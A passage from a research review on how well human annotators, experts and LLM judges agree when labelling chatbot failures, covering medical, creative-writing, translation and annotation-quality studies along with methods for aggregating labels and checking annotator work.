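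The dataset also provides little evidence about personal advice. Under the guidelines, annotators were to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so they would probably have skipped the loan question.

### Physicians judging different medical topics

HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations from OpenAI, uses the same yes/no format for many topics, with physicians reading a model's response and deciding whether it meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians on 34 criteria.

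Most cases were judged by two physicians, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians judged a criterion met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree by chance in about 65% of cases. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.36.

Disagreement ranged from 19.2% for criteria about hedging, which is how a response handles uncertainty, to 30.0% for criteria about asking the user for missing context. It was 25.8% for criteria about emergency referrals. On another measure, macro F1, physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 depending on the theme. Two people guessing at the same rates would score 0.5, so agreement on some themes was only a little better than chance.

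Medical specialty made less difference. A language model assigned each conversation to a specialty. Physicians disagreed on 20.8% of family medicine cases, 24.1% of emergency medicine cases and 25.0% of ophthalmology cases. Disagreement varied somewhat overall, but no two specialties differed clearly once Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for the number of comparisons.

Borgohain and Mariathas also calculated how much of the variation in verdicts came from each source. The individual physician accounted for 2.4% and the criterion for 15.8%, which left 81.8% unexplained. They treat the remainder as disagreement specific to each case, but part of it must come from real differences between responses, since some responses meet a criterion and others don't.

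Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians had separately labelled some of the users' messages by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Disagreement was 28.0% when a message was ambiguous or left out information, 13.4% when the only uncertainty came from unsettled medical science, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty.

Physicians may have applied different criteria to these groups, which could explain some of the gap. Still, the result fits the loan example, where the request doesn't include the rent's due date. Unsettled science may cause less trouble because physicians can agree that it is unsettled and then check whether the response describes it that way.

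### Clinicians and LLM judges in Rwanda

Williams and colleagues also studied medical answers, but they used 11 broad criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. According to *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, the director of clinical services at a Rwandan district hospital recruited the six raters, all senior doctors with at least three years' experience. They rated some answers in English and others in Kinyarwanda. Their average kappa was 0.32, close to the rough figure of 0.36 for HealthBench, but the methods differ so much that this may be a coincidence.

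Five LLM judges also rated the answers. The models agreed with each other more than the clinicians did, with an average kappa of 0.53, but their average kappa with the clinicians was only 0.22. The models evidently shared a standard that differed from the clinicians'. For example, most of them favoured long answers much more strongly than the clinicians did.

The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians' typical scores on only four of the 11 criteria. OpenAI's researchers had reported that GPT-4.1 did as well as physicians on all 34 of HealthBench's criteria. Williams and colleagues think the scoring guides may help explain the difference, since HealthBench asks narrow yes/no questions. The studies also used different models, raters and health systems, which may also have contributed.

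The models gave almost every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians found some bias. Williams and colleagues conclude that the models can't recognise it. They may be right, but the Kenyan physicians in Mwaniki and colleagues' study also found very little bias, giving models' answers average scores of 4.91 to 4.94 out of 5. Either the Kenyan answers were less biased, or experienced local doctors can also disagree about what counts as bias.

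### Which failures users complain about

Users' complaints also vary by domain. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Their annotators were language models rather than people. The main one, Claude Opus 4.6, found failures in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign of having noticed.

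Open objections were most strongly associated with software development. "Silent mismatches", in which the response plausibly answers a request the user didn't mean, clustered in creative writing. These are association scores, which show where a kind of failure is more common than expected, not how often it happens. The differences between domains were weaker when Potts and Sudhof looked at simple probabilities.

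The pattern makes sense, though. A program that doesn't run usually produces an error message, which the user can paste into the chat. A user who wants a bleak story about a lighthouse keeper and gets a sentimental one has no error message to paste. She may rewrite the story herself, decide that it will do, or close the window.

The dataset is large, but its labels are still uncertain. When two models read the conversations themselves, they agreed with a kappa of 0.62 on whether a conversation had failed and whether the failure was visible. Their kappa rose to 0.84 when they read only a summary of signals, such as whether the user had corrected the chatbot. Potts and Sudhof chose the summaries because of the higher agreement, but two annotators who read the same summary will both repeat any mistakes in it.

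The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations were. Most had only one user message, so the user had no chance to object in the chat. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of invisible failures fell to 50%. They also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single messages, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible, but no user was there to react to the new answers.

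A developer who relies on complaints could still misjudge how a model's reliability differs between domains. Suppose the model fails on 100 coding requests and 100 story requests, and users object to 40 of the coding failures and 5 of the bad stories. The complaints would make the model look eight times worse at coding. Training the model on them might improve its code but not its stories.

Complaints also depend on who the users are. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), a follow-up study, found that 59% of failures were visible among the users most skilled with AI and 12% among the least skilled. Language models again did the annotation, and they judged skill partly by whether users questioned and refined the responses, which explains part of the gap. The skilled users also attempted harder tasks, so complaints may overrepresent both hard tasks and skilled users.

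Developers can reduce these distortions by having annotators read a random sample of conversations from each domain, including ones where nobody complained. For stories, developers may also need to ask users what they wanted.

### Checkable and contestable questions

Complaints about code and fiction probably differ partly because users can check code by running it. Checkability may also explain why annotators agree on some judgements and not others. A judgement is checkable if annotators can settle it using evidence and a rule that they all accept.

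Most responses contain both checkable and contestable parts, whatever the subject. If a user asks for a story of under 300 words in the past tense, any annotator can check the length and tense, but annotators may disagree about whether the ending is moving. If a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child, annotators can look up the dose, but they may disagree about whether the answer sounds calm or cold.

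The best test is to have the same people judge several qualities of the same responses. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, three reviewers rated 900 answers to questions based on a German guideline for mouth cancer. The ICC was 0.959 for accuracy, 0.968 for comprehensiveness and 0.737 for clarity.

These figures are for the three reviewers' average score. If the ICC of the average is *A*, the ICC for one reviewer is

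*A* / (3 − 2*A*)

This gives about 0.89 for accuracy, 0.91 for comprehensiveness and 0.48 for clarity. The reviewers could presumably check accuracy and comprehensiveness against the guideline, but they couldn't use it to judge clarity.

The ICC for clarity may also be lower because the answers differed less in clarity than in accuracy. Researchers could test this by making some answers harder to follow.

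The gap can be even wider in creative writing. Annotators who judged feedback on stories agreed almost completely on what kind of feedback it was, but hardly at all on whether a story was perfect.

HealthBench provides weaker support. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify its criteria as factual, procedural or normative (requiring a judgement about what is good or appropriate). Physicians disagreed more about the criteria that the models tended to call normative. But this measure, together with the length of the criterion and the response, explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. The models agreed only moderately on which criteria were normative, which would make a real effect harder to detect.

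Being able to check something also doesn't mean anyone will. In the pilot, the copy-editors took only 10 to 15 minutes per article, which left little time to look up facts. Users don't always check either. Potts and Sudhof found that the confident false answers users accepted were associated with factual subjects, where users could in principle have looked up the answer.

The table lists some of these figures with earlier ones for fiction and mental-health advice. Rows from different studies are not comparable, so the last column does not rank the domains. For example, general requests score higher than medicine partly because the researchers removed many of the disagreements first.

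| Domain | Judgement | Raters | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and search answers | Is it slop? | 3 copy-editors | Kappa, range across pairs | −0.12 to 0.11 |
| News and search answers | Are there factual problems? | 3 copy-editors | Kappa | 0.18 |
| News and search answers | Are there problems of tone? | 3 copy-editors | Kappa | 0.01 |
| General requests | Which response is better? | 3 to 5 annotators, closest 3 kept | Weighted kappa | 0.90 |
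| Code | Which response is better? | 3 to 5 software engineers, closest 3 kept | Weighted kappa | 0.90 |
| Medical conversations | Does it meet the criterion? | Usually 2 physicians | Raw agreement | 77.5% |
| Rwandan health workers' questions | Scores on 11 criteria | 6 clinicians | Kappa, average across pairs | 0.32 |
| Mouth cancer guideline | How accurate is it? | 3 reviewers | ICC for one reviewer | 0.89 |
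| Mouth cancer guideline | How clear is it? | 3 reviewers | ICC for one reviewer | 0.48 |
| Mental-health advice | How correct is it? | 3 psychiatrists | ICC for one rater | 0.20 |
| Feedback on stories | Is it praise, suggestions or both? | 3 annotators | Alpha | 0.95 |
| Feedback on stories | Is the story perfect, as the feedback claims? | 3 annotators | Alpha | 0.15 |

A direct test would have the same annotators judge both stories and medical answers, using one checkable and one contestable yes/no question for each. The researchers would choose responses so that roughly half failed on each question, to keep rare failures from distorting the comparison. If checkability matters more than subject, annotators should agree well on the story's word count and the medicine's dose, and less well on the story's ending and the answer's tone. If they agree less about stories on both questions, fiction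 itself is probably harder to judge.

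## Do expert annotators give better failure signals?

Expert annotators often find failures that other people miss, but mainly failures within their own expertise. At least four kinds of expertise could help someone judge the loan answer.

| Kind of expertise | Example | What it might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | A lawyer | No federal law makes siblings repay loans within a year |
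| Skill in the craft | A debt counsellor | The answer doesn't address why the brother needs the money |
| Practice in annotation | Someone who has marked thousands of responses and always rereads the request | The rent is missing |
| Familiarity with model output | Someone who uses chatbots all day | The opening compliment is a stock phrase |

Many experts have more than one of these, which makes it hard to tell which one helped.

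"Better" can also mean that experts find more real errors, agree with each other more, or predict more accurately what users want. Success at one doesn't guarantee the others. Psychiatrists agreed poorly with each other about mental-health advice despite their expertise, and scientists overlooked invented citations in answers about their own papers.

### Trained writers and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared 28 readers from graduate creative writing (MFA) programmes with 516 general readers with college degrees. The MFA readers first wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts from each author.

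Readers then saw a writer's passage beside a model's, without knowing where either came from, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style. The MFA readers never judged their own work.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, making a separate version for each, and repeated the comparisons. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means readers favoured the human writers.

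| Comparison | Odds ratio, MFA | Odds ratio, general | Chose the model, MFA | Chose the model, general | Kappa, MFA | Kappa, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted models | 0.13 | 1.82 | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Style, prompted models | 0.16 | 1.06 | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Quality, fine-tuned model | 1.87 | 5.42 | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Style, fine-tuned model | 8.16 | 16.65 | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

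The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. They divide the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the writer's, so if readers choose the model's with probability *p*,

odds ratio = (*p* / (1 − *p*))²

An odds ratio of 0.13 means that MFA readers still chose the model's passage about 27% of the time, a weaker preference than the almost eight to one that the ratio might suggest. The percentages for the prompted models come from the same conversion, which also reproduces the published percentages for the fine-tuned model.

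On prompted text, the two groups had opposite preferences, and there is no answer key to determine which group was right. But the kappas show that the MFA readers agreed with each other much more than the other group did.

Fine-tuning may have changed the MFA readers' minds by removing writing habits they had learned to dislike. An automatic detector identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, MFA readers were less likely to choose those the detector scored as more machine-written, while general readers' choices were barely related to the score. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between the detector's score and the MFA readers' choices. The comparison between prompted and fine-tuned passages is imperfect because the fine-tuned ones came from only one of the three models and covered only 30 of the 50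 authors.

The experts' reasons were also more useful than the general readers'. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed the explanations that the 28 writers and 131 general readers gave for their choices. The writers' explanations averaged 126 words and the general readers' 79. General readers tended to say that a passage flowed well or was easy to follow. The writers more often quoted a line and explained what was wrong with it, and different writers often picked out the same fault. For example, two writers objected that an imitation of Annie Ernaux explained too much. A developer can act on that complaint more readily than on "easier to follow", which could describe almost any difference between two passages.

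### Is low agreement noise or varied taste?

With a kappa of 0.08, two general readers would choose the same passage about 55% of the time, compared with 51% by chance. For MFA readers, the figures are about 77% and 61%.

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the general readers' choices as "a distinct preference pattern rather than mere noise". The choices can't all be noise, because people tossing coins wouldn't choose the models 57% of the time over nearly 3,000 judgements. But they could still be mostly noise, since readers who had a reason to choose the model in 14 cases out of 100 and tossed a coin in the other 86 would also choose it 57% of the time.

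The researchers excluded readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations. This removes the worst cases, but most people take over two minutes to read two 300-word passages, so someone who skimmed both could easily have passed the time check.

Some evidence suggests that general readers apply different criteria from one another. In *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024), 68 readers scored film synopses for creativity without being given a definition of the word. Afterwards, 21 said they had judged the writing style, another 21 said how original or predictable the story was, and 22 didn't answer.

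*The Reader is the Metric* offers weaker support. It modelled the preferences of 101 readers from five earlier studies and found two broad groups. One group, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to sentence structure and readability, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to themes, rhythm and shifts in sentiment. This could explain why experts and general readers disagree, but not why general readers disagree with each other, since most of them fell into the same group. The five studies also used different stories, which may account for part of the split.

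In the table above, general readers' kappa after fine-tuning was 0.26 for style but only 0.12 for quality. They agreed more on style, where they had the author's original to compare with and one passage was usually much closer to it. Inattentive clicking can't easily explain that difference, so some of the disagreement about quality probably comes from how vague "better written" is. Nobody retested the readers to see how stable each person's taste was.

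Low agreement matters less if a developer only needs an average. If kappa is treated as roughly an ICC, the reliability of the average of *n* readers is

*n*κ / (1 + (*n* − 1)κ)

Nineteen general readers judged the quality of each prompted pair, and their average judgment has a reliability of 0.62, compared with 0.68 for three MFA readers. A large group of general readers can therefore measure its own average preference almost as reliably as three trained writers can measure theirs. But adding more general readers won't turn that average into an estimate of what trained writers think.

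### Recognising a machine's habits

People who often use language models for writing are very good at recognizing machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested this in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* with 300 non-fiction articles, half of them written by models. In the first 60, five frequent users identified 93% of the machine-written articles and mislabeled about 3% of the human-written ones. Four people who didn't use models for writing identified 57% and mislabeled about 52%, which is close to guessing. Yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, not far below the frequent users' 4.4.

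Only the five frequent users judged all 300 articles, including some that the researchers had paraphrased or had told a model to make sound more human. Their majority vote was wrong on one article. Individually they were less reliable, and one of them caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro and none of those the researchers had told o1-pro to make sound human.

Familiarity with models may not fully explain the result. The researchers found one frequent user who did almost perfectly, then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. These people used models for work such as editing and copywriting, so they may also have been unusually attentive readers. A comparison with editors who never use chatbots would help separate the effect of familiarity from that of attentive reading.

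Recognising that a model wrote a text is also a different task from finding the text's failures. Every chat response comes from a model, so detecting this doesn't help an annotator. Stylistic signs of AI writing, such as frequent use of "crucial", can appear in an accurate, helpful answer and be absent from a sentence that cites an invented law.

The skill should still help annotators notice some failures. The frequent users' clues included formulaic structure, vaguely optimistic conclusions and a lack of originality, which readers may reasonably count as faults. Non-users tended to suspect any fancy word, but frequent users knew which words models overuse, and this knowledge could help an annotator notice a stock phrase in a single response.

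But familiarity could also make annotators too harsh on phrases that an ordinary user might not notice. The MFA readers might have reacted similarly to prompted text. They were detecting failures if they disliked clichés for being bad writing, but partly detecting the text's origin if they disliked anything that reminded them of ChatGPT. The study can't fully separate these reasons, because clichés are bad writing and also suggest that a model wrote the text.

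### Translators who changed the rankings

The clearest evidence that experts find more real errors comes from machine translation, where annotators can check each sentence against the original. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-examined translations from a 2020 competition. Professional translators read whole documents and marked up to five errors in each segment. The penalty was usually 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, and it was 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse.

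In the competition, crowdworkers had ranked a human translation from Chinese into English last of the nine they scored. Based on the professionals' error marks, it ranked second of ten, behind another human translation. Across all the systems, the two rankings were negatively correlated. The two groups differed in more than expertise, because the crowdworkers had compared each translation with a reference translation and didn't use the Chinese source.

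Another part of the study isolates the effect of expertise better. Crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals scored the same translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. For English into German, the crowdworkers' average scores for the ten systems ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. The professionals ranked all three human translations at the top, but the crowdworkers ranked the one that linguists had paraphrased as freely as possible fifth. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers favour literal translations because they are easier to check.

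The professionals' simple scores produced nearly the same ranking as the detailed error marks. So for ranking the systems, hiring professionals seems to have mattered more than having them mark every error. The marks were more useful for diagnosis because they showed that most of the major errors were mistranslated words and phrases.

Even experienced professionals miss many errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators who regularly mark translation errors reviewed translations they had already marked, without being told whose marks they were seeing. They added 30% more errors for Chinese into English and 41% more for English into German, and deleted about 10%. Their revised marks also agreed slightly better with other translators' marks, so at least some of the additions were probably real errors.

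Before any rechecking, two translators' error marks overlapped with a character-level F1 of only 0.31 to 0.35. Experts can improve a ranking even when they often mark different passages, but a developer who treats one expert's marks as a complete list of errors will train a model to repeat the mistakes that expert missed.

### When expertise adds little

Some annotators who are called experts have little relevant expertise. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, to nobody in particular or to one specific person. Crowdworkers who had reported "English language" skills to their recruitment platform were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other crowdworkers. Local students, chosen for their good results in linguistics classes, were right 80.8% of the time, although English was their second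 language.

The platform's "English language" category was probably too vague, since someone might tick it because they studied syntax or because they are good at spelling. The students' advantage is uncertain, because there were only seven of them and the gap wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.104). Two had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. The study is therefore stronger evidence against trusting self-declared expertise than for the value of linguistic training.

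The annotators' mistakes also exposed a problem with the answer key. Hartmann's instructions classed words such as "everyone" as plural, but many annotators treated them as referring to nobody in particular, and Hartmann later revised the categories. The problem affected only three items, so it hardly changes the scores, but it shows that an annotator's answer can be reasonable even when it is wrong by an expert's codebook.

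Real expertise may also be unnecessary when the task is simple. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from crowdworkers, students and an expert for 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the simpler task, annotators identified which aspect of the restaurant a sentence praised or criticised, such as the food or the service. In the harder task, they also marked the words that named that aspect.

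The researchers trained the same models on each group's labels, then tested them on sentences that two experienced annotators had labelled. The table gives F1 scores for agreement within each group and for one of the trained models, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Annotators | Agreement, simple task | Agreement, marking words | Trained model, simple task | Trained model, marking words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
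| Students | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Experts | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

On the simple task, the expert's and the crowdworkers' labels produced almost equally good models. On the harder task, the model trained on the expert's labels was clearly better. The crowdworkers often marked far too many words or split one phrase into several pieces.

The students' low agreement on the simple task came largely from two who misread the guidelines and labelled every aspect, even those the sentence didn't mention. Three students labelled each sentence, and the majority vote probably removed most of these mistakes, since the resulting model was as good as the others. Low agreement therefore doesn't always mean the final labels are bad.

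The expert, a doctoral student, had the advantages of having helped create the original dataset and of correcting existing labels, while the others labelled from scratch. The two experts whose agreement appears in the table labelled the test sentences instead, and discussed their disagreements between batches. So the study mainly shows the value of practice and familiarity with the guidelines.

The result for the simple task won't apply to every simple question about a chat response. Anyone who reads German can tell that a diner disliked the soup, but it takes legal knowledge to answer "Does this response contain a false legal claim?", which is also a yes/no question.

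### The case against relying on experts

Experts are expensive, and costs rise quickly when a study needs many judgements. MFA readers earned $75 for judging the quality of ten pairs, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking needed 951 professional ratings per system for English-to-German translation and 3,720 for Chinese-to-English.

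But hiring enough general readers to match experts' reliability may save little money. If a general reader takes four minutes per pair, 19 of them cost about $19, compared with $22.50 for three MFA readers whose average is similarly reliable. Researchers can also simplify expert-style tasks. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) describes a method in which annotators mark translation errors and their severity but not their type. It was 32% faster than full error marking, produced higher agreement and didn't require annotators trained in the error categories. However, developers lose most of the diagnosis because the errors aren't labeled by type.

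Expert panels also tend to be small, so one unusual person can distort the results. Freitag and colleagues had six professional translators rate Chinese-to-English translations, and the harshest gave almost 80% more error points than the most lenient. To reduce the effect of such differences, the researchers had each translator judge all ten systems' versions of the same documents, so a harsh translator lowered every system's score. They also rotated the translators through all 20 possible groups of three.

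Another solution is to use a few experts to check a larger group. *MENLO* (2025) studied how natural chat responses sound in 47 languages, using three annotators per language supplied by a contractor. The researchers also hired one closely trained expert for each of 43 languages and compared the two sets of labels to find severe errors and blind spots. This comparison shows where the expert and the other annotators disagree, but with only one expert per language, it can't show when the expert is the one who missed something.

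A more serious objection is that experts may agree because they were taught the same taste. The MFA readers came from similar American programmes, and their colleagues had written the human passages they preferred. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who describes how such programmes moved from teaching "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the following decades. A panel trained in another period might have agreed just as closely, but about different faults.

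The MFA readers favoured the fine-tuned model, though, so they weren't simply loyal to their colleagues. Critics who share the same training can still be right, and some of their criticisms, such as a complaint about repetition, are easy to check. For matters of taste, a developer could recruit annotators from several writing traditions, including romance novelists, newspaper editors and MFA graduates.

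Finally, experts may be poor judges of what users want. General readers, who are probably closer to the people who buy books, preferred even the prompted models' writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon also cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI's passages. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), a study of very short Spanish stories, occasional readers cared more than literary experts about whether a story was readable, entertaining and moving.

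The same problem arises with emotional support. According to *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers consistently rated messages as more empathic than experts did, which the researchers call "empathy inflation". The median weighted kappa between the two groups was 0.33. But the experts applied formal frameworks that the crowdworkers had never studied, so the gap doesn't show which group better predicted how the recipient would feel.

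Users' preferences and experts' criticisms measure different things. A user may love an answer about a loan because she doesn't know that the law it cites is invented. The developer should follow a lawyer's judgment on that false claim. But a lawyer's opinion about the warmth of the opening is worth no more than anyone else's, so the developer should ask users or apply a written policy.

A complaint about style can reflect missing knowledge, personal taste, or both. One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long". Wallace was famous for very long sentences, so an expert might call them a success. The reader may not have known this, or may have known it and disliked the passage anyway. A developer could find out by explaining Wallace's style and asking again. If the reader now approves, the complaint came from missing knowledge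 that an expert could supply. If the reader still hates the sentences, the complaint accurately reflects their taste, even though the expert is right about Wallace's style.

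## What makes failure labels more trustworthy?

Developers can get better labels from clearer instructions, more annotators, better checks or help from a language model. Each remedy works on a different kind of mistake. Mistakes that all the annotators make are the hardest to fix, because most remedies depend on annotators disagreeing.

### Training annotators on borderline cases

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers compare step-by-step instructions written by language models with reference versions. The crowdworkers listed every "critical failure", meaning one serious enough to stop the reader from reaching the goal. For example, one model explained how to sell a share in a jointly owned apartment but left out the 30 days that the co-owners have to buy it first.

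In early pilots, many annotators either flagged any difference from the reference or missed obvious failures because the text read smoothly. For example, one set of instructions said to cut a board into five equal pieces and later to put the largest piece on top. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, was only 0.273.

These two habits need opposite corrections, so telling everyone to be stricter wouldn't have helped. Chang and colleagues improved the training material and added examples showing where a harmless difference becomes a critical failure. They then gave candidates a short test and chose the three who understood the task best. Those three labelled 200 examples with an alpha of 0.593.

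The researchers changed several things at once, so the training may account for only part of the rise. Picking the best three candidates probably helped a lot, and a company that needs thousands of annotators can't be so selective. The three also agreed much less about where the first failure occurred (0.307) than about whether there was one.

Good training can also teach annotators to repeat the reference's mistakes. When GPT-4.1 checked the reference instructions, it rejected 3.4% of them as not achieving their goal.

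*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors on one OpenAI project summarise what they think the user wants before they rate and critique several responses. Writing the summary makes them pay attention to the request, which the crowdworkers in de Langis and colleagues' study seldom reread. It also lets a developer see whether two annotators who disagree understood the request differently.

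The contractors sometimes also see an overview of the user's earlier chats, which can include where the user lives. The overview could settle questions the conversation leaves open, such as which country's law applies to a loan. But it exposes more of the user's private life to strangers, and Cox gives no figures on whether either step improves the labels.

### Combining several people's labels

Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses contain a failure. Three annotators each catch 40% of the failures and wrongly flag 5% of the sound responses, and their mistakes are independent. The developer can require at least two flags to count a response as a failure, or only one.

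| Rule | Failures caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| At least two of three | 35 | 7 | 84% |
| Any of the three | 78 | 128 | 38% |

All three annotators catch a given failure 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time, and exactly two catch it 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 28.8% of the time, so a majority catches it about 35% of the time. At least one annotator catches it 1 − 0.6³ = about 78% of the time. The same calculations with 5% in place of 40% give the false alarm rates.

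The better rule depends on what the developer will do with the labels. A majority vote suits training, where false alarms are harmful. Counting any flag suits a search for rare but dangerous advice, especially if someone then carefully checks the flagged responses, which would mean reading about 207 instead of 1,000.

Both rules lose their advantage if the annotators make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all three flag the same responses, and either rule gives the same result as using one annotator. The majority's flags are then right 47% of the time instead of 84%, and counting any flag catches 40% of the failures instead of 78%.

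In a less extreme and more realistic case, half the failures are invented laws that none of the three annotators can recognise, and each annotator catches 80% of the rest. Each still catches 40% overall. But counting a response as a failure when any annotator flags it now catches only 50% of failures, and hiring more people like them can't raise that figure. A majority vote catches 45%, more than before, because the annotators concentrate on the same visible failures. It still misses every invented law, so the developer might conclude that the model never invents any.

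This blind spot is also hard to notice because it makes the annotators look better. Each annotator now catches 80% of the failures that any other annotator catches. A developer who estimates missed failures from that overlap would think each annotator had missed 20% of all failures, when each had actually missed 60%.

Shared false alarms harm a majority vote most. If the three annotators all learned a mistaken rule, such as failing every answer without a disclaimer, they may wrongly flag the same 45 sound responses. Only 44% of the majority's flags will then be right, even if the annotators catch failures independently.

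Replacing one of the three annotators with a lawyer would help catch invented laws if one annotator's flag is enough. Under a majority vote, the other two would outvote the lawyer whenever they missed the invented law.

### Giving skilled annotators more weight

A majority vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, instead trained language models to predict the correct label while estimating each annotator's skill. They assume that

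P(annotator gives label *y*) = β × P(model gives label *y*) + (1 − β) / *K*

where *K* is the number of possible labels and β is the annotator's skill, from 0 for someone who guesses at random to 1 for a perfect expert.

Suppose the labels are "failure" and "sound", and the model is 90% sure that a response contains a failure. By the formula, an annotator with a β of 0.9 would call it sound 14% of the time, and one with a β of 0.1 would do so 46% of the time. A "sound" label from the skilled annotator is therefore unexpected, so training makes the model less sure of the failure or lowers its estimate of the annotator's skill. The unskilled annotator would give that label almost half the time anyway, so it changes little.

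Unlike voting, this method works even when each response has only one label. It can also estimate an annotator's skill separately for each task, so it could give that annotator's labels high weight on formatting and low weight on medicine.

Models trained this way were on average 2.9 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative on three collections of crowdworkers' labels, such as whether a Wikipedia comment was a personal attack. But Ghiasvand and colleagues kept only the most and least accurate annotators from each collection, so the gain would probably be smaller with an ordinary mix of annotators. They also did not test the method on chat responses, where failures are harder to define than personal attacks.

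A more basic problem is that the skill estimates come from the labels. If only the lawyer flags invented laws, the model may classify those responses as sound, because everyone else did, and then estimate that the lawyer is guessing. The researchers ran simulations in which annotators' mistakes followed a fixed pattern, and the method still helped. But the simulations picked at random which questions each annotator got wrong, so they didn't include a failure that nearly everyone overlooks.

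### Checks and pay

Companies often have an expert check a sample of each annotator's work. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed annotators who judge some pairs of responses carefully and answer the rest at random. On three of four preference datasets, an expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 judgements per annotator to tell careful work from careless work reasonably well, even under optimistic assumptions. For an annotator who produces 1,000 judgements a week, that is a tenth to half of one week's work, so it might make as much sense for the company to pay experts to do the annotation.

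Careful people often disagree about which response is better, which makes it hard to identify careless annotators by comparing their choices with an expert's. Suppose a careful annotator agrees with the expert on 65% of pairs. Someone who is careful only 80% of the time and guesses otherwise would agree on 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 50% = 62%, and it takes many checks to detect a difference of three points.

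Liu and colleagues propose showing annotators some pairs twice. If a careful annotator makes the same choice 95% of the time, one who is careful 80% of the time and guesses otherwise will do so 86% of the time. Detecting this nine-point gap takes far fewer checks, and the company doesn't need an expert.

However, repeated pairs test only consistency. An annotator who always picks the longer response without reading either will pass, because the analysis assumes that careless people choose at random. Planted errors are a better test for failures with a known answer, such as a wrong date.

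The company also has to decide how the checks affect pay. It could give a bonus to everyone who passes a threshold, or raise pay steadily with the share of checks passed. Liu and colleagues measured the company's loss under each scheme compared with an ideal in which it can observe quality perfectly. With *n* checks, the loss is proportional to 1/√(*n* log *n*) for the bonus and 1/*n* for steadily rising pay. Going from 100 to 400 checks cuts the loss by a bit more than half with the bonus and by three quarters with rising pay.

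This result depends on annotators being able to adjust their effort by any amount. With a bonus, an annotator already well above the threshold gains almost nothing by working harder. But earlier theoretical work found that bonuses are best when annotators can choose only from a few fixed levels of effort. Nobody paid real annotators under the two schemes, so the analysis is better evidence about how incentives could work than about which scheme a company should adopt.

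Pay also can't give annotators knowledge or time they lack. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study still made many mistakes when their full pay depended on hidden tests.

### Annotators who secretly use AI

Some annotators ask a chatbot to do the judging. In September 2026, 404 Media reported that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed contractors for this (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). The report drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. One said that people used AI "all the time", and another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said it bans the practice and removes anyone it catches.

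According to the documents, reviewers were told not to use AI detectors because the tools are unreliable. Instead, they looked for signs of AI use such as repetitive words, too many dashes and work finished very quickly. These signs are also weak evidence, since some people naturally write like that. They work mainly for written comments, because a contractor who asks a chatbot which response is better and clicks on its choice leaves no text to inspect.

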